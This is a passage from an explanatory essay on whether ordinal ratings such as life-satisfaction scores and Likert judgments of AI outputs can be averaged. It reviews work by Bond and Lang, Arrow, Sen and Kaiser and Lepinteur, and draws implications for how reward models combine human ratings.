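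Schroeder and Yitzhaki recoded German data in which people rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. In the usual coding, people with higher household incomes were more satisfied and people with more children were slightly less satisfied. A recoding that shrank the distances between low levels of satisfaction reversed both signs, so that income appeared to make people less satisfied. The reversal for children is unsurprising, since the original coefficient was only −0.015. The reversal for income is more striking, but Kaiser and Vendrik object that the recoded scales are irregular and rather ad hoc. When Schroeder and Yitzhaki compared people only with themselves in other years, both coefficients kept their signs.

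Dominance often failed in their comparisons. In seven areas of life over six years, the satisfaction distributions of German and non-German residents crossed in 24 of 42 comparisons, and those of men and women in 41 of 42. Among 34 countries, the distributions of school mathematics scores crossed in 273 of 561 pairs. Some of these crossings are probably noise, since the distributions of two groups with nearly identical ratings can easily cross by chance. The counts also don't show how uneven a coding would have to be to reverse the averages, and how often reversals happen in practice depends on that.

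### Why a latent-score model does not settle the matter

A natural response is to model a latent score instead of coding the categories. In an ordered probit model, each person has an unobserved score, the scores in a group follow a normal distribution, and a person reports "pretty happy" when their score lies between two thresholds. An ordered logit model uses a logistic distribution. Both models use only the order of the categories, so recoding them doesn't change the results.

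This immunity arises because both models, in their standard form, assume that a group difference shifts the whole distribution up or down without changing its shape. Two such distributions never cross, so the models assume dominance instead of testing for it. Schroeder and Yitzhaki fitted ordered logits to eight years of German data and found a significant difference in satisfaction between people of German and non-German origin in five of those years. In three of those five, the actual distributions crossed.

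Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, take the argument further by letting the spread of the latent scores differ between groups. An example from an earlier working paper, Bond and Lang (2014), shows what can then happen:

| Answer | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 20% | 15% |
| Pretty happy | 25% | 30% |
| Not too happy | 55% | 55% |

Group 1 dominates, so its average is higher under every coding of the three categories. But if we fit a normal distribution to each group, with the lower threshold at 0 and the upper at 1, the estimated latent averages are −0.18 for group 1 and −0.14 for group 2, so group 1 appears less happy.

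The reversal comes from the difference in spread. Group 1 has a larger share of people above the upper threshold but the same share below the lower one, so its normal curve must be wider. Its standard deviation is about 1.40, against 1.10 for group 2. Because 55% of each group lies below 0, the centre of each curve is about 0.126 standard deviations below 0, which is further down for the wider curve. In effect, the model assigns lower happiness to the "not too happy" people in group 1 than to those in group 2, although the same share of each group chose that answer.

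The cumulative curves of two normal distributions with different spreads cross exactly once. With centres m₁ and m₂ and spreads s₁ and s₂, they cross at (m₂s₁ − m₁s₂)/(s₁ − s₂). Neither distribution then dominates, and the argument about gaps applies again, this time with a boundary at every point of the latent score. Stretching the latent scale enough on one side of the crossing reverses the order of the averages. If the spreads are equal, the curves do not cross and the ranking holds under any rescaling of the latent score. But spreads estimated from large samples are almost never exactly equal, and a test that fails to reject equality does not establish it.

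The stretch need not be exotic. Replace each latent score x with e^(cx), where c is a positive number. This function is increasing, so everyone stays in the same category once the thresholds move too, and the model fits the data exactly as well as before. The scores now follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, and a group with original mean μ and standard deviation σ has the average

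e^(cμ + c²σ²/2)

As c grows, the term with the variance σ² outweighs the term with the mean, so the group with the wider spread eventually has the higher average. Replacing x with −e^(−cx) creates a long lower tail, which eventually gives the wider group the lower average. One of these two functions therefore reverses the order, whichever group leads under the normal distribution. In the example above, any c greater than about 0.1 gives group 1 the higher average again.

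Bond and Lang apply this to Moving to Opportunity, an experiment that gave randomly chosen families in US public housing a voucher for moving to a low-poverty area. If happiness is normally distributed, the voucher group has a higher average than the control group (0.60 against 0.44), but the control group has a wider spread. The averages become equal at c = 1.33, and above that the control group's average is higher. Rescaling can therefore reverse the comparison of average happiness, but it doesn't change the experiment's effect on the share of people in each category or the separate evidence that moving reduced psychological problems.

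The 2019 article covers nine prominent research areas, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness. In all nine, Bond and Lang reverse the standard result with transformations they consider plausible. They also find that none of the nine meets the strict condition for a ranking to hold with no assumption about the distribution of latent scores. Bond and Lang (2018), the online appendix, gives this condition for three categories. The happier group must have nobody in the bottom category, because their scores could be arbitrarily low, and the other group must have nobody in the top one. The happier group's share in the top category must also be at least as large as the other group's share in the middle.

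The appendix also ranks 59 countries by average happiness. Nigeria comes first if happiness is assumed to have a long upper tail, about as skewed as the distribution of US wealth, and last if the lower tail is assumed to be that long instead. The correlation between the two rankings is only 0.19, although both assumptions fit the answers equally well.

Kaiser and Vendrik accept the mathematics but not the conclusion that it undermines happiness research. They assume that people who choose the same category have the same average happiness regardless of group, whereas Bond and Lang let that average vary. The survey records only the category, so neither side can check this directly. Kaiser and Vendrik call reversals that depend entirely on such unseen differences "highly speculative". In their analysis of German data, almost no standard result could change sign unless people used the scale in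 a strongly uneven way.

The test on categories is exact for a reward built from category codes, because every "mostly helpful" becomes the same number and differences within a category never reach the training algorithm. But if quality varies within a category, Bond and Lang's objection applies, and dominance in the ratings is not enough for a developer to conclude that one model's answers have higher average quality. Oparina and Srisuma (2019) point out in *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* that comparing medians avoids the reversal.

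### Averages that reverse a rater's own preference

Differences within a category can mislead even when the categories are evenly spaced. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) show this in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* for the usual way of comparing text-generation systems. People rate sample outputs, often from 1 to 5, and the system with the higher average is judged better.

Suppose a rater privately values each text somewhere between 0 and 5 and rounds up to the next whole number. Every text from system X is worth 2.9 to the rater, while half the texts from system Y are worth 2.1 and half 3.1. X is worth more on average, 2.9 against 2.6. But the rater gives all of X's texts a 3 and gives Y's texts 3s and 4s in equal numbers, so Y has the higher average rating, 3.5 against 3.0. Rounding added 0.1 to X's average and 0.9 to Y's. The order reverses whenever rounding adds more to the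 less valuable system's average than to the other's, by a margin larger than the true difference in value.

Y's ratings dominate X's here, so Y has the higher average rating under every increasing coding, even though the rater values X's texts more on average. When one system's ratings dominate, recoding them can't change the order of the averages, but that order may still be wrong because the rater rounded. Rounding up adds less than one point to any text's score, so it can reverse the order only when the true averages are less than a point apart. As Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note, new systems often improve on old ones by small amounts, so many comparisons fall in this range.

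They also ran an experiment with 90 crowdworkers, who read stories by a human and by four sizes of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. Based on earlier research, they expected five results: each larger model should beat the next smaller one, the human should beat the smallest model, and the human should tie with the largest. Averaging the workers' five-point ratings recovered two of these results, while asking the same workers for the percentage chance that one system was the better writer recovered all five.

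This is weaker evidence of reversal than it sounds. In two of the three failures, the larger model got the higher average, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the third, the largest model was rated significantly higher than the human where the researchers expected a tie, but that expectation could be wrong. The two methods also measure different things, since one evaluates single stories and the other whole systems, so the experiment cannot show how much of the discrepancy comes from unequal gaps or rounding.

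### How researchers justify averaging

Few researchers who average ratings justify treating the distances between categories as meaningful. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a 2019 survey by Amidei and colleagues of research on text generation. Of the 38 papers that used Likert scales (ordered scales like the five-point one), 31 treated the distances as meaningful, and only one of them justified doing so.

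The habit extends beyond text generation. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) reviewed 94 papers from the 2024 edition of CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction. Of the 527 statistical tests on ordinal data that it could classify, 319 relied on distances between categories. Nearly half of these, 154, were non-parametric tests, which many researchers consider safe for ordinal data. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, for example, ranks the differences between paired scores, and the sizes of those differences depend on how the categories are coded.

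Syiem and Velloso recommend cumulative link models, which include ordered probit and ordered logit, with a version for experiments in which the same person gives several ratings. Only ten of the analyses they reviewed used one. These models estimate the thresholds from the data instead of assuming equal gaps, and in that respect they clearly improve on averaging codes.

Ordinal regression models do not remove the problem that Bond and Lang raise. To introduce the method, Syiem and Velloso assume that a new feature shifts the average latent score and leaves the variance alone, and this assumption guarantees a ranking. If a researcher lets the variance differ between conditions, the order of the latent averages depends on the latent scale. Researchers can let readers check for dominance by reporting the model's estimates of the share of ratings above each boundary, which do not depend on that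 scale.

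## Which ways of combining ratings respect an ordinal scale

When two sets of ratings are ranked by their average codes, the ranking stays the same under every recoding only if one set dominates the other. Some other ways of combining ratings give rankings that never depend on the coding. In *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, Marichal and Mesiar (2009) review the theorems that identify them. The theorems cover any rule that takes a fixed number of coded ratings and returns one number, as an average does. A rule qualifies if the order of any two of its results, including a tie, stays the same under every admissible rescaling.

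### One scale for all raters

Suppose first that all raters share an ordinal scale, so that a recoding applies the same increasing function to everyone's scores. If raising a rating never lowers the result, and the result equals the raters' common rating when they all agree, then the only rules that respect the scale are those built from minimum and maximum. With three raters, one such rule takes the higher of Ben's and Carol's ratings, then returns the lower of that and Ann's rating.

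If the rule must also treat all raters alike, it must be an order statistic, which sorts the ratings and returns the one in a fixed position, such as the lowest, the second lowest or the highest. With an odd number of raters, the median is the only order statistic that treats the two ends of the scale alike.

If we drop the condition that raising a rating never lowers the result, some stranger rules also respect an ordinal scale, including the mode (the most frequent rating). The mode of 2, 4 and 4 is 4. If one of the 4s rises to 5, all three ratings are equally frequent. Marichal and Mesiar break such ties by taking the lowest rating, so the mode falls to 2. Training on modes could therefore penalise an answer because a rater liked it more.

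The theorem also assumes that the codes can be any numbers in an open interval, so even the top and bottom categories have no fixed number. It further assumes that the rule works unchanged on every ordinal scale, which excludes many rules. A developer with two raters and three categories could choose from 19,683 tables that give a result for each of the nine pairs of ratings, but Marichal and Mesiar point out that only four rules for two raters work on every scale.

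### The proof for two raters and three categories

Suppose Ann rates an answer "poor", coded 1, and Ben rates it "good", coded 3. The combined result must lie between 1 and 3, because two ratings of "poor" give 1, two of "good" give 3, and raising a rating never lowers the result.

Suppose two raters disagree about an answer, one rating it 1 and the other 3, and a rule combines their ratings into 2.2. An answer that both raters call "fair" gets whatever number codes "fair". If that number is 2, the disputed answer ranks higher, and if it is 2.5, the fair one does. Both codings keep the categories in order, so a rule that respects the ordinal scale cannot give 2.2. The same argument rules out every other number strictly between 1 and 3, so the result has to be one of the two ratings.

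Whichever it is, the same choice applies to every answer that Ann rates lower than Ben, because an increasing function can turn 1 and 3 into any other pair of codes in the same order. Answers that Ben rates lower involve a separate choice. Two choices with two options each give the four rules:

| If Ann's rating is lower, take | If Ben's rating is lower, take | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| The lower | The lower | Minimum |
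| The higher | The higher | Maximum |
| The lower | The higher | Always Ann's rating |
| The higher | The lower | Always Ben's rating |

Ranking answers by their minimum rating can give a different order when Ann's codes change separately from Ben's. Ann rates answer P "fair" and answer Q "good", while Ben rates P "good" and Q "poor". If both raters' codes for "poor", "fair" and "good" are 1, 2 and 3, the minimum is 2 for P and 1 for Q. If Ann's codes become 0, 0.5 and 3, the minimum for P drops to 0.5 and Q ranks higher. Changing one rater's codes can also change the order when answers are ranked by their maximum rating.

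Whenever Ann prefers Q and Ben prefers P, recoding each rater's scale separately can turn their four numbers into those of any other disagreement of this kind. A rule whose results don't change under these recodings must therefore settle all such disagreements in favour of the same person, or else call them all ties. Calling them all ties doesn't work, because an answer rated "poor" by Ann and "good" by Ben would tie with one they rated "fair" and "poor" respectively, and also with one they rated "good" and "fair". Those two would then tie with each other, although both raters prefer the second.

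Marichal and Mesiar's theorem for separate scales covers any number of raters and doesn't assume that higher ratings raise the combined rating. Under the theorem, the combined rating must either depend on one rater alone or be the same for every answer. If the rule has to treat two or more raters alike, every answer gets the same combined rating, which is useless as a reward.

### Arrow, Sen and comparisons between people

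The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a closely related theorem in 1951. In his setting, each person ranks at least three alternatives, and a rule turns every possible set of rankings into one complete and consistent social ranking. Arrow showed that no such rule can meet all three of these conditions: if everyone prefers x to y, the social ranking puts x above y; the social ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank those two; and no single person dictates the outcome.

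If any increasing function can be applied to a person's scores, only their ranking is preserved, so Arrow's setting amounts to allowing each person's scores to be rescaled separately. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) state his theorem in this form in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* and, like Marichal and Mesiar, reach a rule that follows one person.

Amartya Sen, also an economist, extended Arrow's framework in 1970 by asking which comparisons between people a rule presupposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out the main cases, including these:

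| Changes that lose no information | What remains comparable | A rule that survives |
|---|---|---|
| A separate increasing function for each person | Each person's own levels | Follow one person |
| A separate shift and stretch for each person | Each person's own differences | Follow one person |
| One increasing function for everybody | Levels across people | Minimum |
| A separate shift for each person, one stretch for everybody | Differences across people | Sum |

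Surprisingly, the impossibility remains in the second row, even though each person now has a full interval scale. Blackorby and Bossert explain that ranking two alternatives uses only two numbers per person, and a shift and a stretch can turn any two different numbers into any other two in the same order. So when we compare one pair at a time, separate interval scales allow no more than separate ordinal scales do.

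### Adding up helpfulness, accuracy and safety

The inputs to a rule can also be one answer's scores on several criteria. Suppose a developer codes helpfulness, accuracy and safety from 0 to 4 and sets

reward = 3 × helpfulness + 2 × accuracy + 2 × safety

Answer D scores 4 on helpfulness, 3 on accuracy and 2 on safety, while answer E scores 3 on all three. If the developer recodes the five safety categories as 0, 0.5, 1, 3 and 4 and leaves everything else alone, the order reverses:

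| Answer | Reward with safety coded 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Reward with safety coded 0, 0.5, 1, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| D | 12 + 6 + 4 = 22 | 12 + 6 + 2 = 20 |
| E | 9 + 6 + 6 = 21 | 9 + 6 + 6 = 21 |

The reversal happens when the gap between the two safety categories is more than 1.5 times the gap between the top two helpfulness categories. As with HelpSteer2's goodness score, changing a weight cannot undo an uneven recoding like this one.

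Because the weights are fixed, two steps up in helpfulness make up for exactly three steps down in safety in this formula, wherever on the two scales those steps fall. This reflects what the developer wants only if the steps within each criterion are equal and a step on one criterion is worth a known number of steps on another. Sen's result shows that equal steps within each criterion would not be enough. Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, derives weighted averages from a few general conditions, but one of them is that all the inputs share an interval scale.

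Weighted sums may still be right, but justifying them takes evidence beyond the ratings. HelpSteer2 provides some by tuning its weights on a benchmark. But those weights were fitted to the 0–4 coding, and the search varied only the relative weights of the criteria, keeping the steps within each criterion equal.

Some rankings of answers survive a separate recoding of each criterion. If one answer scores at least as high as another on every criterion, it still does after recoding, but this rule leaves pairs such as D and E unranked. A developer could also rank by safety and use helpfulness only to break ties, which amounts to following one criterion. A less drastic option is to reject every answer below a chosen safety category and rank the rest by helpfulness. This ranking survives recoding because the cut-off is a category, which keeps its meaning when its number changes. The theorem for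 separate scales does not cover this rule, because it assumes that no category has a special role. The developer still has to decide where to put the cut-off, and answers that pass it get no credit for additional safety.

### The price of the median

If raters share a scale, the median is the obvious replacement for the mean, but it produces many ties. *Grading and Ranking Large number of candidates* (2023) gives the simplest case, in which there are six grades and seven candidates, so at least two must get the same grade. HelpSteer2 has five categories and more than 21,000 answers. If each answer's score were the median of three ratings, two answers picked at random would tie at least a fifth of the time, however the medians were distributed.

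Some of these ties discard information that doesn't depend on the coding. In the earlier example, answer A had ten 3s and answer C had six 3s and four 4s. Both have a median of 3, but C has the higher average under every increasing coding.

Tie-breaking can recover some of this. Majority judgment, Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki's voting method, picks the candidate with the highest median and breaks ties by removing one median rating from each tied candidate and comparing the medians again. C moves ahead of A after three removals. *Tie-breaking the Highest Median* (Fabre, 2020) compares other tie-breaking rules, which use the shares of ratings above and below the median. *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* (2022) gives a formula for one of them, which adds the share above to the median and subtracts the share below, so C scores 3.4 and A scores 3. If the shares only break ties, the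 ranking doesn't depend on how the ratings are coded as numbers. But the 0.4 gap between C and A is as arbitrary as any other distance, and a training method that uses distances would need a justification for it.

The median can also leave a large minority without influence. Suppose five raters give one answer scores of 4, 4, 4, 0 and 0, and all give another a 3. The first answer has the higher median, although two raters found it useless. *The strange "Majority Judgment"* objects that choosing by the best median amounts to finding which half of the population to neglect to satisfy the other half.

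How much it matters that the median ignores a minority depends on why the minority disagrees. If the two low scores come from careless raters, ignoring them helps, and HelpSteer2 discarded outlying scores for that reason. If they come from the only two raters who noticed a dangerous instruction, the median leaves out the information the developer most needs. Taking the minimum would protect against that, but one careless rater could then give any answer a low score. Order statistics such as the median and minimum have another advantage. Balinski and Laraki proved that, under these rules, a rater who wants the group's grade to be close to their own gains nothing by exaggerating.

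All order statistics still require raters to share a scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some voters may be tougher graders than others, so one voter's A may not be a stronger signal than another's B. In the earlier example of raters who mean different things by "likely", medians put the 75% and 85% answers in the wrong order, as averages did.

### Median regression on happiness data

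Chen, Oparina and colleagues (2019), in *Have Econometric Analyses of Happiness Data Been Futile?*, use medians to analyse the surveys that Bond and Lang had criticised. With only three categories, the medians of the answers would often tie, so they compare medians of the latent score instead. An increasing function applied to every latent score maps the old median to the new one, so it cannot reverse the order of two medians.

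The simplest suggestion from Chen and colleagues is to interpret existing estimates as medians instead of means. In an ordered probit or logit model, the latent scores follow a symmetric distribution, so their mean and median are equal. Researchers who have let the spread differ between groups therefore don't need to recalculate anything. Chen and colleagues conclude that the standard findings then hold in all nine research areas that Bond and Lang examined.

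The order of the medians can depend on the assumed shape of the curve, which weakens this defence. In Bond and Lang's three-category example, 55% of each group chose "not too happy", so both medians lie in the bottom category, but we can't tell from the answers where in it they lie. The fitted normal curves put group 2's median higher, even though group 1's answers dominate group 2's. Rescaling can't reverse that order, but assuming a different shape might.

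Chen and colleagues also estimate a model that does not assume a shape for the distribution of latent scores. It assumes only that the median latent score is a weighted sum of characteristics such as income, age and marriage, and that everyone has the same thresholds. They fit it by minimising the total absolute difference between the reported and predicted categories, rather than the squared differences used in ordinary regression. This is hard to compute because the total changes in jumps as the weights vary. They recast it as a mixed-integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and solve it for 9,500 answers to the US happiness question, 500 from each of 19 survey years between 1974 and 2006.

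Chen and colleagues tested median regression on the Easterlin paradox, the observation that richer people are happier than poorer people at any given time, but that a country does not become happier as it grows richer. In all three models (probit, logit and the one without an assumed shape), median happiness did not trend upwards as national income rose. The most flexible model supports only the half of the paradox about national income, because it assumes that personal income has a positive effect. Median regression is practical on a modest dataset, but it is less clear that it would scale to a reward model, since Chen and colleagues had to use a sample of the survey to keep the computation manageable.

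### Counting how often one output wins

Another approach uses only each rater's own ordering. It compares two outputs by counting how many raters score each one higher. These counts stay the same even if each rater's scores are rescaled by a different increasing function, provided the same people rate both outputs. If different people rate them, the method has to compare one person's 4 with another's 3, which requires a shared scale.

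The trouble starts with three outputs:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Rater 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Rater 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Three raters can prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. This is Condorcet's paradox. No reward can reproduce these majority preferences, because X's number would have to be higher than Y's, Y's higher than Z's, and Z's higher than X's. Replacing majority voting with another way of deciding each pair doesn't remove the problem. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) restates Arrow's result to make explicit that any rule that meets his other conditions must sometimes fail to produce a consistent ranking.

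The Borda count gives each output a point for every other output that a rater places below it, then adds up the points. Ranking outputs by their totals avoids cycles, but the ranking depends on which outputs are in the comparison. Suppose three raters prefer X to Y and two prefer Y to X. With only these outputs, X wins by 3 points to 2. Now add an output Z, which the first three raters put last and the other two put between Y and X. X gets 6 points, Y gets 7 and Z gets 2, so Y wins, although no rater has changed their mind about X and Y. When a training method rewards an output for its rank within a batch, the reward also depends on the other outputs in the batch.

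Counting also gives a preference for a 5 over a 1 the same weight as a preference for a 5 over a 4. Separate ordinal scales can't support any finer distinction, but counting loses information if raters meant something by the larger distance. Philosophers still disagree about what these methods show. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) accepts that social choice does not strictly require comparisons of welfare between people, but argues that the old claim that it does holds up well when read more broadly.

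## How far people's use of a scale departs from equal spacing

Rules that use only the order of the categories, such as the median, give the same ranking under every coding that preserves that order. One such coding is 1, 1.01, 1.02, 1.03 and 5, in which the top step is more than a hundred times as large as the other three combined. Few raters can have used a five-point scale that way. If ratings carry even rough information about distance, this coding deserves less weight than 1 to 5, and a developer who accepts only conclusions that hold under it may reject sound ones.

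### Arguments against Stevens's rule

Stevens held that, strictly speaking, nobody should average ordinal numbers. The best-known attack on this rule is a 1953 story by the psychometrician Frederic Lord. A professor sells football players their shirt numbers from a vending machine, and the first-year players complain that theirs are too low. A statistician averages the numbers to check the complaint. When the professor protests that shirt numbers are only labels, the statistician replies that "the numbers don't remember where they came from".

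Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021), in *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation*, review the decades of argument that followed. Gaito defended Lord by arguing that the type of scale is a matter for measurement theory, separate from the assumptions a statistical test needs, such as normally distributed data. Townsend and Ashby responded with cases in which ignoring the scale leads to a misleading test result. Scholten and Borsboom pointed out that the statistician in Lord's story uses the averages to test whether someone has tampered with the vending machine. The machine's bias does have an interval scale, so on their reading Lord's example obeys Stevens's rule.

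Adams and colleagues took a milder position in 1965, holding that no calculation is wrong in itself and that only the statement someone draws from it can be inappropriate. This view leads back to the criterion of meaningfulness. Computing that answer B averages 3.2 and answer A averages 3.0 is acceptable, but the claim that raters valued B more on average needs support, because it holds under some codings and fails under others.

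Stephen Robertson, who worked on search engines, discussed a technique that seemed to improve searches when researchers took the ordinary mean of a performance score, but to worsen them when they took the geometric mean, which amounts to averaging logarithms. He argued that without a reason to think either version of the score has equal intervals, both are equally valid and measure different things. He also suggested treating a conclusion as robust if it is hard to find a transformation that changes it, though this doesn't settle how to judge a transformation that does.

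In 1950 the psychologist Clyde Coombs described a scale between ordinal and interval, the ordered metric scale, on which people can say which of two distances is larger but not by how much. Knowing which gaps are larger would be enough to rank A and B in some cases. B's lead is 0.4g₃ + 0.4g₄ − 0.6g₂, where g₂ is the gap between categories 2 and 3, g₃ the gap between 3 and 4, and g₄ the gap between 4 and 5. If raters agreed that g₂ is no larger than either g₃ or g₄, B's lead would be at least 0.2g₂, and B would win under every coding consistent with that judgement.

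### The dispute over search-engine scores

Researchers who evaluate search engines have argued over whether a score's values must be equally spaced before it can be averaged. One common score, reciprocal rank, is 1 if the first relevant result is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and 0 if there is none. Fuhr objected in 2017 that the drop from first place to second is as large as the drop from second place to no relevant result, and concluded that researchers should stop computing reciprocal rank.

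Ferrante and colleagues proposed a way to make scores equally spaced: list every possible page of results, sort the pages by score, and replace each score with its position in that order. This can change which engine scores higher. Suppose engine X always puts the first relevant result second, while engine Y puts it first for half of all queries and finds nothing relevant in the top three for the rest. Both have an average reciprocal rank of 0.5. If the four possible scores are instead 0, 1, 2 and 3, X averages 2 and Y averages 1.5. When Ferrante and colleagues applied their method to several common scores, it changed about 25% of the decisions about which systems differed significantly.

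Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, argues that unequal gaps are legitimate if something outside the data justifies each number. His main example is a university that pays its four ranks of professor $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week. Although the ranks are ordinal and there is no average professor, the average salary is meaningful. Similarly, if users value a first-place result twice as much as a second-place one, reciprocal rank measures that value, and spacing the scores equally would distort it.

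Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022) replied in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* that Moffat had misunderstood the terms "meaningfulness" and "interval scale". Meaningfulness in the technical sense does not depend on whether the numbers seem sensible. An interval scale must satisfy a solvability condition, which requires that whenever one difference is larger than another, some object marks off the smaller difference inside the larger one. No rank has a salary $50 above the associate professor's $850, so the salaries fail the condition, and Ferrante and colleagues conclude that averaging them is not allowed.

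In *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data* (2023), Moffat gives an example of what this would forbid. Of eight professors, two earn $700, three earn $750, one earns $850 and two earn $1,000, for an average of $812.50. Ferro confirmed by email that he considers this average inappropriate if no other salary levels exist. Moffat points out that the average would presumably become acceptable if the university added levels of $800, $900 and $950, even if nobody earned them.

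Moffat has the stronger argument about salaries. Dollars already form a scale, whatever salaries a university pays, and comparing two departments' average pay gives the same result in euros. The solvability condition matters when someone has to build a scale using only comparisons of differences. Equal spacing can also follow from how a theory defines distance. *An Intrinsic Framework of Information Retrieval Evaluation Measures* (2023) measures the distance between two rankings by counting the rankings that lie between them, and under that definition only equally spaced scores form an interval scale.

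For ratings of chatbot answers, though, neither side helps much. Ranking five categories by position gives 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which most developers already use, so the repair assumes equal spacing without providing evidence for it. Moffat's defence requires an outside reason for each number, and Moffat concedes that we learn little from a mean if the analyst could choose any coding.

Moffat's example closest to a developer's choice of coding is a conference whose chairs code referees' verdicts as −3, −2, −1, +1, +2 and +3. The chairs deliberately make the gap between "weak reject" and "weak accept" twice as large as the others. They might accept different papers under a different coding, which Moffat finds acceptable as long as they choose the coding on principle before seeing its results. A developer could do the same, but the average rating would then reflect the developer's policy as well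 as the raters' opinions. To represent what the raters meant, someone has to find out how they space the categories.

### A measure of uneven spacing

Caspar Kaiser and Anthony Lepinteur collected such evidence for *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, which they revised in June 2026. They first needed a way to say how far a coding is from equal spacing. Their measure, which they call the cost and write as C, is

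C = standard deviation of the gaps / largest possible standard deviation of the gaps

The largest possible value is the one for a coding with the same number of categories and the same total range. It occurs when one gap takes up the whole range and the others are zero. On a five-point scale whose four gaps add up to 4, that maximum is √3, or about 1.73. The cost is therefore 0 for equal gaps and 1 for a single jump. Applied to some codings and labels from earlier sections, it gives:

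| Spacing | Gaps | C |
|---|---|---|
| The usual coding from 1 to 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Hancock and Volante's agreement labels | 21, 37, 14, 26, 38, 26 | 0.14 |
| HelpSteer2's helpfulness coding, squared | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0.32 |
| The coding that put A well ahead of B | 1, 2, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.35 |
| A single jump | 0, 4, 0, 0 | 1 |

Kaiser and Lepinteur derive a family of such measures from five conditions. The most important are that the cost rises when a large gap grows and a small one shrinks by the same amount, and that the cost doesn't depend on where the uneven gaps are on the scale. They prefer the version based on the standard deviation because it is easy to interpret. In that version, a coding with a cost of 0.1 is as uneven as a mixture of 10% single jump and 90% equal spacing.

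If we allow only codings with a cost of 0, we treat the ratings as an interval scale, and if we allow every cost up to 1, we treat them as merely ordinal. We can also set a limit between 0 and 1 and check whether a conclusion holds for every coding within it.

### How people space a life-satisfaction scale

To find a sensible limit, Kaiser and Lepinteur surveyed 549 people in the UK and 578 in the US in April 2026. Respondents first rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. They then saw a line with a slider for each number. The sliders for 0 and 10 were fixed at the ends, and respondents moved the other nine until the distances matched how they had understood the scale. Those nine started in random positions to avoid suggesting an answer. Before the task, respondents had to show that they understood it by reproducing a pattern in which one gap was larger than another, and they had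 to spend at least a minute on the task itself.

Among the 883 people who passed the checks, the average cost was 0.165. Kaiser and Lepinteur then made two corrections. They set a person's cost to zero if the sliders were nearly equally spaced and the person confirmed that this was intentional, which lowered the average to 0.149. They also estimated how much each person's final slider positions still depended on the random starting positions, as would happen if moving the sliders felt like too much effort. With both corrections, their preferred estimate of the average cost was 0.174 (95% confidence interval 0.161 to 0.187). The British and American averages were similar, at 0.167 and 0.180.

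About 36% of respondents had a cost of zero, meaning their spacing was equal. Roughly another third had costs below 0.2, and few had costs above 0.5. Age, income and other personal characteristics explained less than 6% of the variation, although people with more education used slightly more even spacing. Knowing who the raters are would therefore not help a developer much in correcting for uneven spacing.

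Kaiser and Lepinteur describe this scale use as only mildly uneven, but sliders left in random positions would have an average unevenness score (cost) of only about 0.3. If 36% of people score zero and the overall average is 0.174, the others average about 0.27, which is not far below random. Some of this is probably noise. Because the score cannot be negative, careless placement tends to raise it, so a confidence interval that excludes zero is weaker evidence of uneven spacing than it appears.

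Three other methods gave broadly similar results:

| Method | How it finds the gaps | Average C |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Tells a random half of people to treat the scale as equally spaced, then compares their answers with everyone else's | 0.12 |
| Direct questions | Asks people how large each gap is | 0.12 |
| Height | Compares people's ratings of their own height with their actual height | 0.14 |
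| Weight | Does the same with weight | 0.17 and 0.24 in two surveys |

The comparison with height and weight is especially useful because it doesn't depend on people's ability to describe how they use a scale. If people who rate their height as 6 are on average 3 centimetres taller than those who rate it as 5, and those who rate it as 7 are another 4 centimetres taller, the two gaps are 3 and 4. This assumes that people use a scale for height in the same way as one for life satisfaction. The prompting, height and weight methods also estimate one set of gaps for the whole group, which is closer to what a developer needs for a single coding than an average of individuals' departures from equal spacing. If individuals' uneven gaps differ at random, they partly cancel out when many people's ratings are combined.

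Kaiser and Lepinteur also tested the part of Bond and Lang's objection that concerns differences within a category. Respondents in a 2024 survey chose a whole number, then placed themselves more exactly on a continuous scale. Regressions on the exact answers and on the whole numbers gave nearly the same coefficients. That is reassuring for an 11-point scale, although the exact answers are also self-reports and come from people who had just committed to a category. With three or five categories, more variation could be hidden within each one.

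### Which published results survive

Kaiser and Lepinteur next asked how many published findings depend on equal spacing. They reproduced 73 papers on wellbeing from leading economics journals, with 1,610 regressions and 28,522 coefficients. For each coefficient, they looked for the least uneven coding that would reverse its sign.

The search starts with Kaiser and Vendrik's test for irreversibility, which checks whether a variable's slopes at the category boundaries all have the same sign. An 11-point scale has ten boundaries, so the test needs ten regressions. The coefficient for any new coding is then a weighted sum of the ten slopes. Kaiser and Lepinteur show that the test also works for regressions that compare people only with themselves over time, and for those that use instrumental variables to isolate a causal effect.

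According to Kaiser and Vendrik, mixed signs mean that the variable has opposite effects in different parts of the distribution, and adding control variables or interactions to the regression may explain why. In the earlier example, where longer answers got fewer ratings of both 1 and 5, length might help on difficult questions and hurt on simple ones. Analysing the two kinds of question separately could then give two results that survive every recoding instead of one that doesn't.

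About 60% of the coefficients could change sign under some increasing recoding. The share fell to about 25% when unevenness was limited to the range that Kaiser and Lepinteur consider plausible, up to about 0.15 to 0.20. Other measures of unevenness gave 28% and 30% for comparable ranges. These figures overstate the risk to the papers' main conclusions, because 81% of the coefficients belong to control variables that the papers never printed. The coefficients discussed in the papers were less likely to change sign, and those significant at the 5% level almost never did so within the plausible range.

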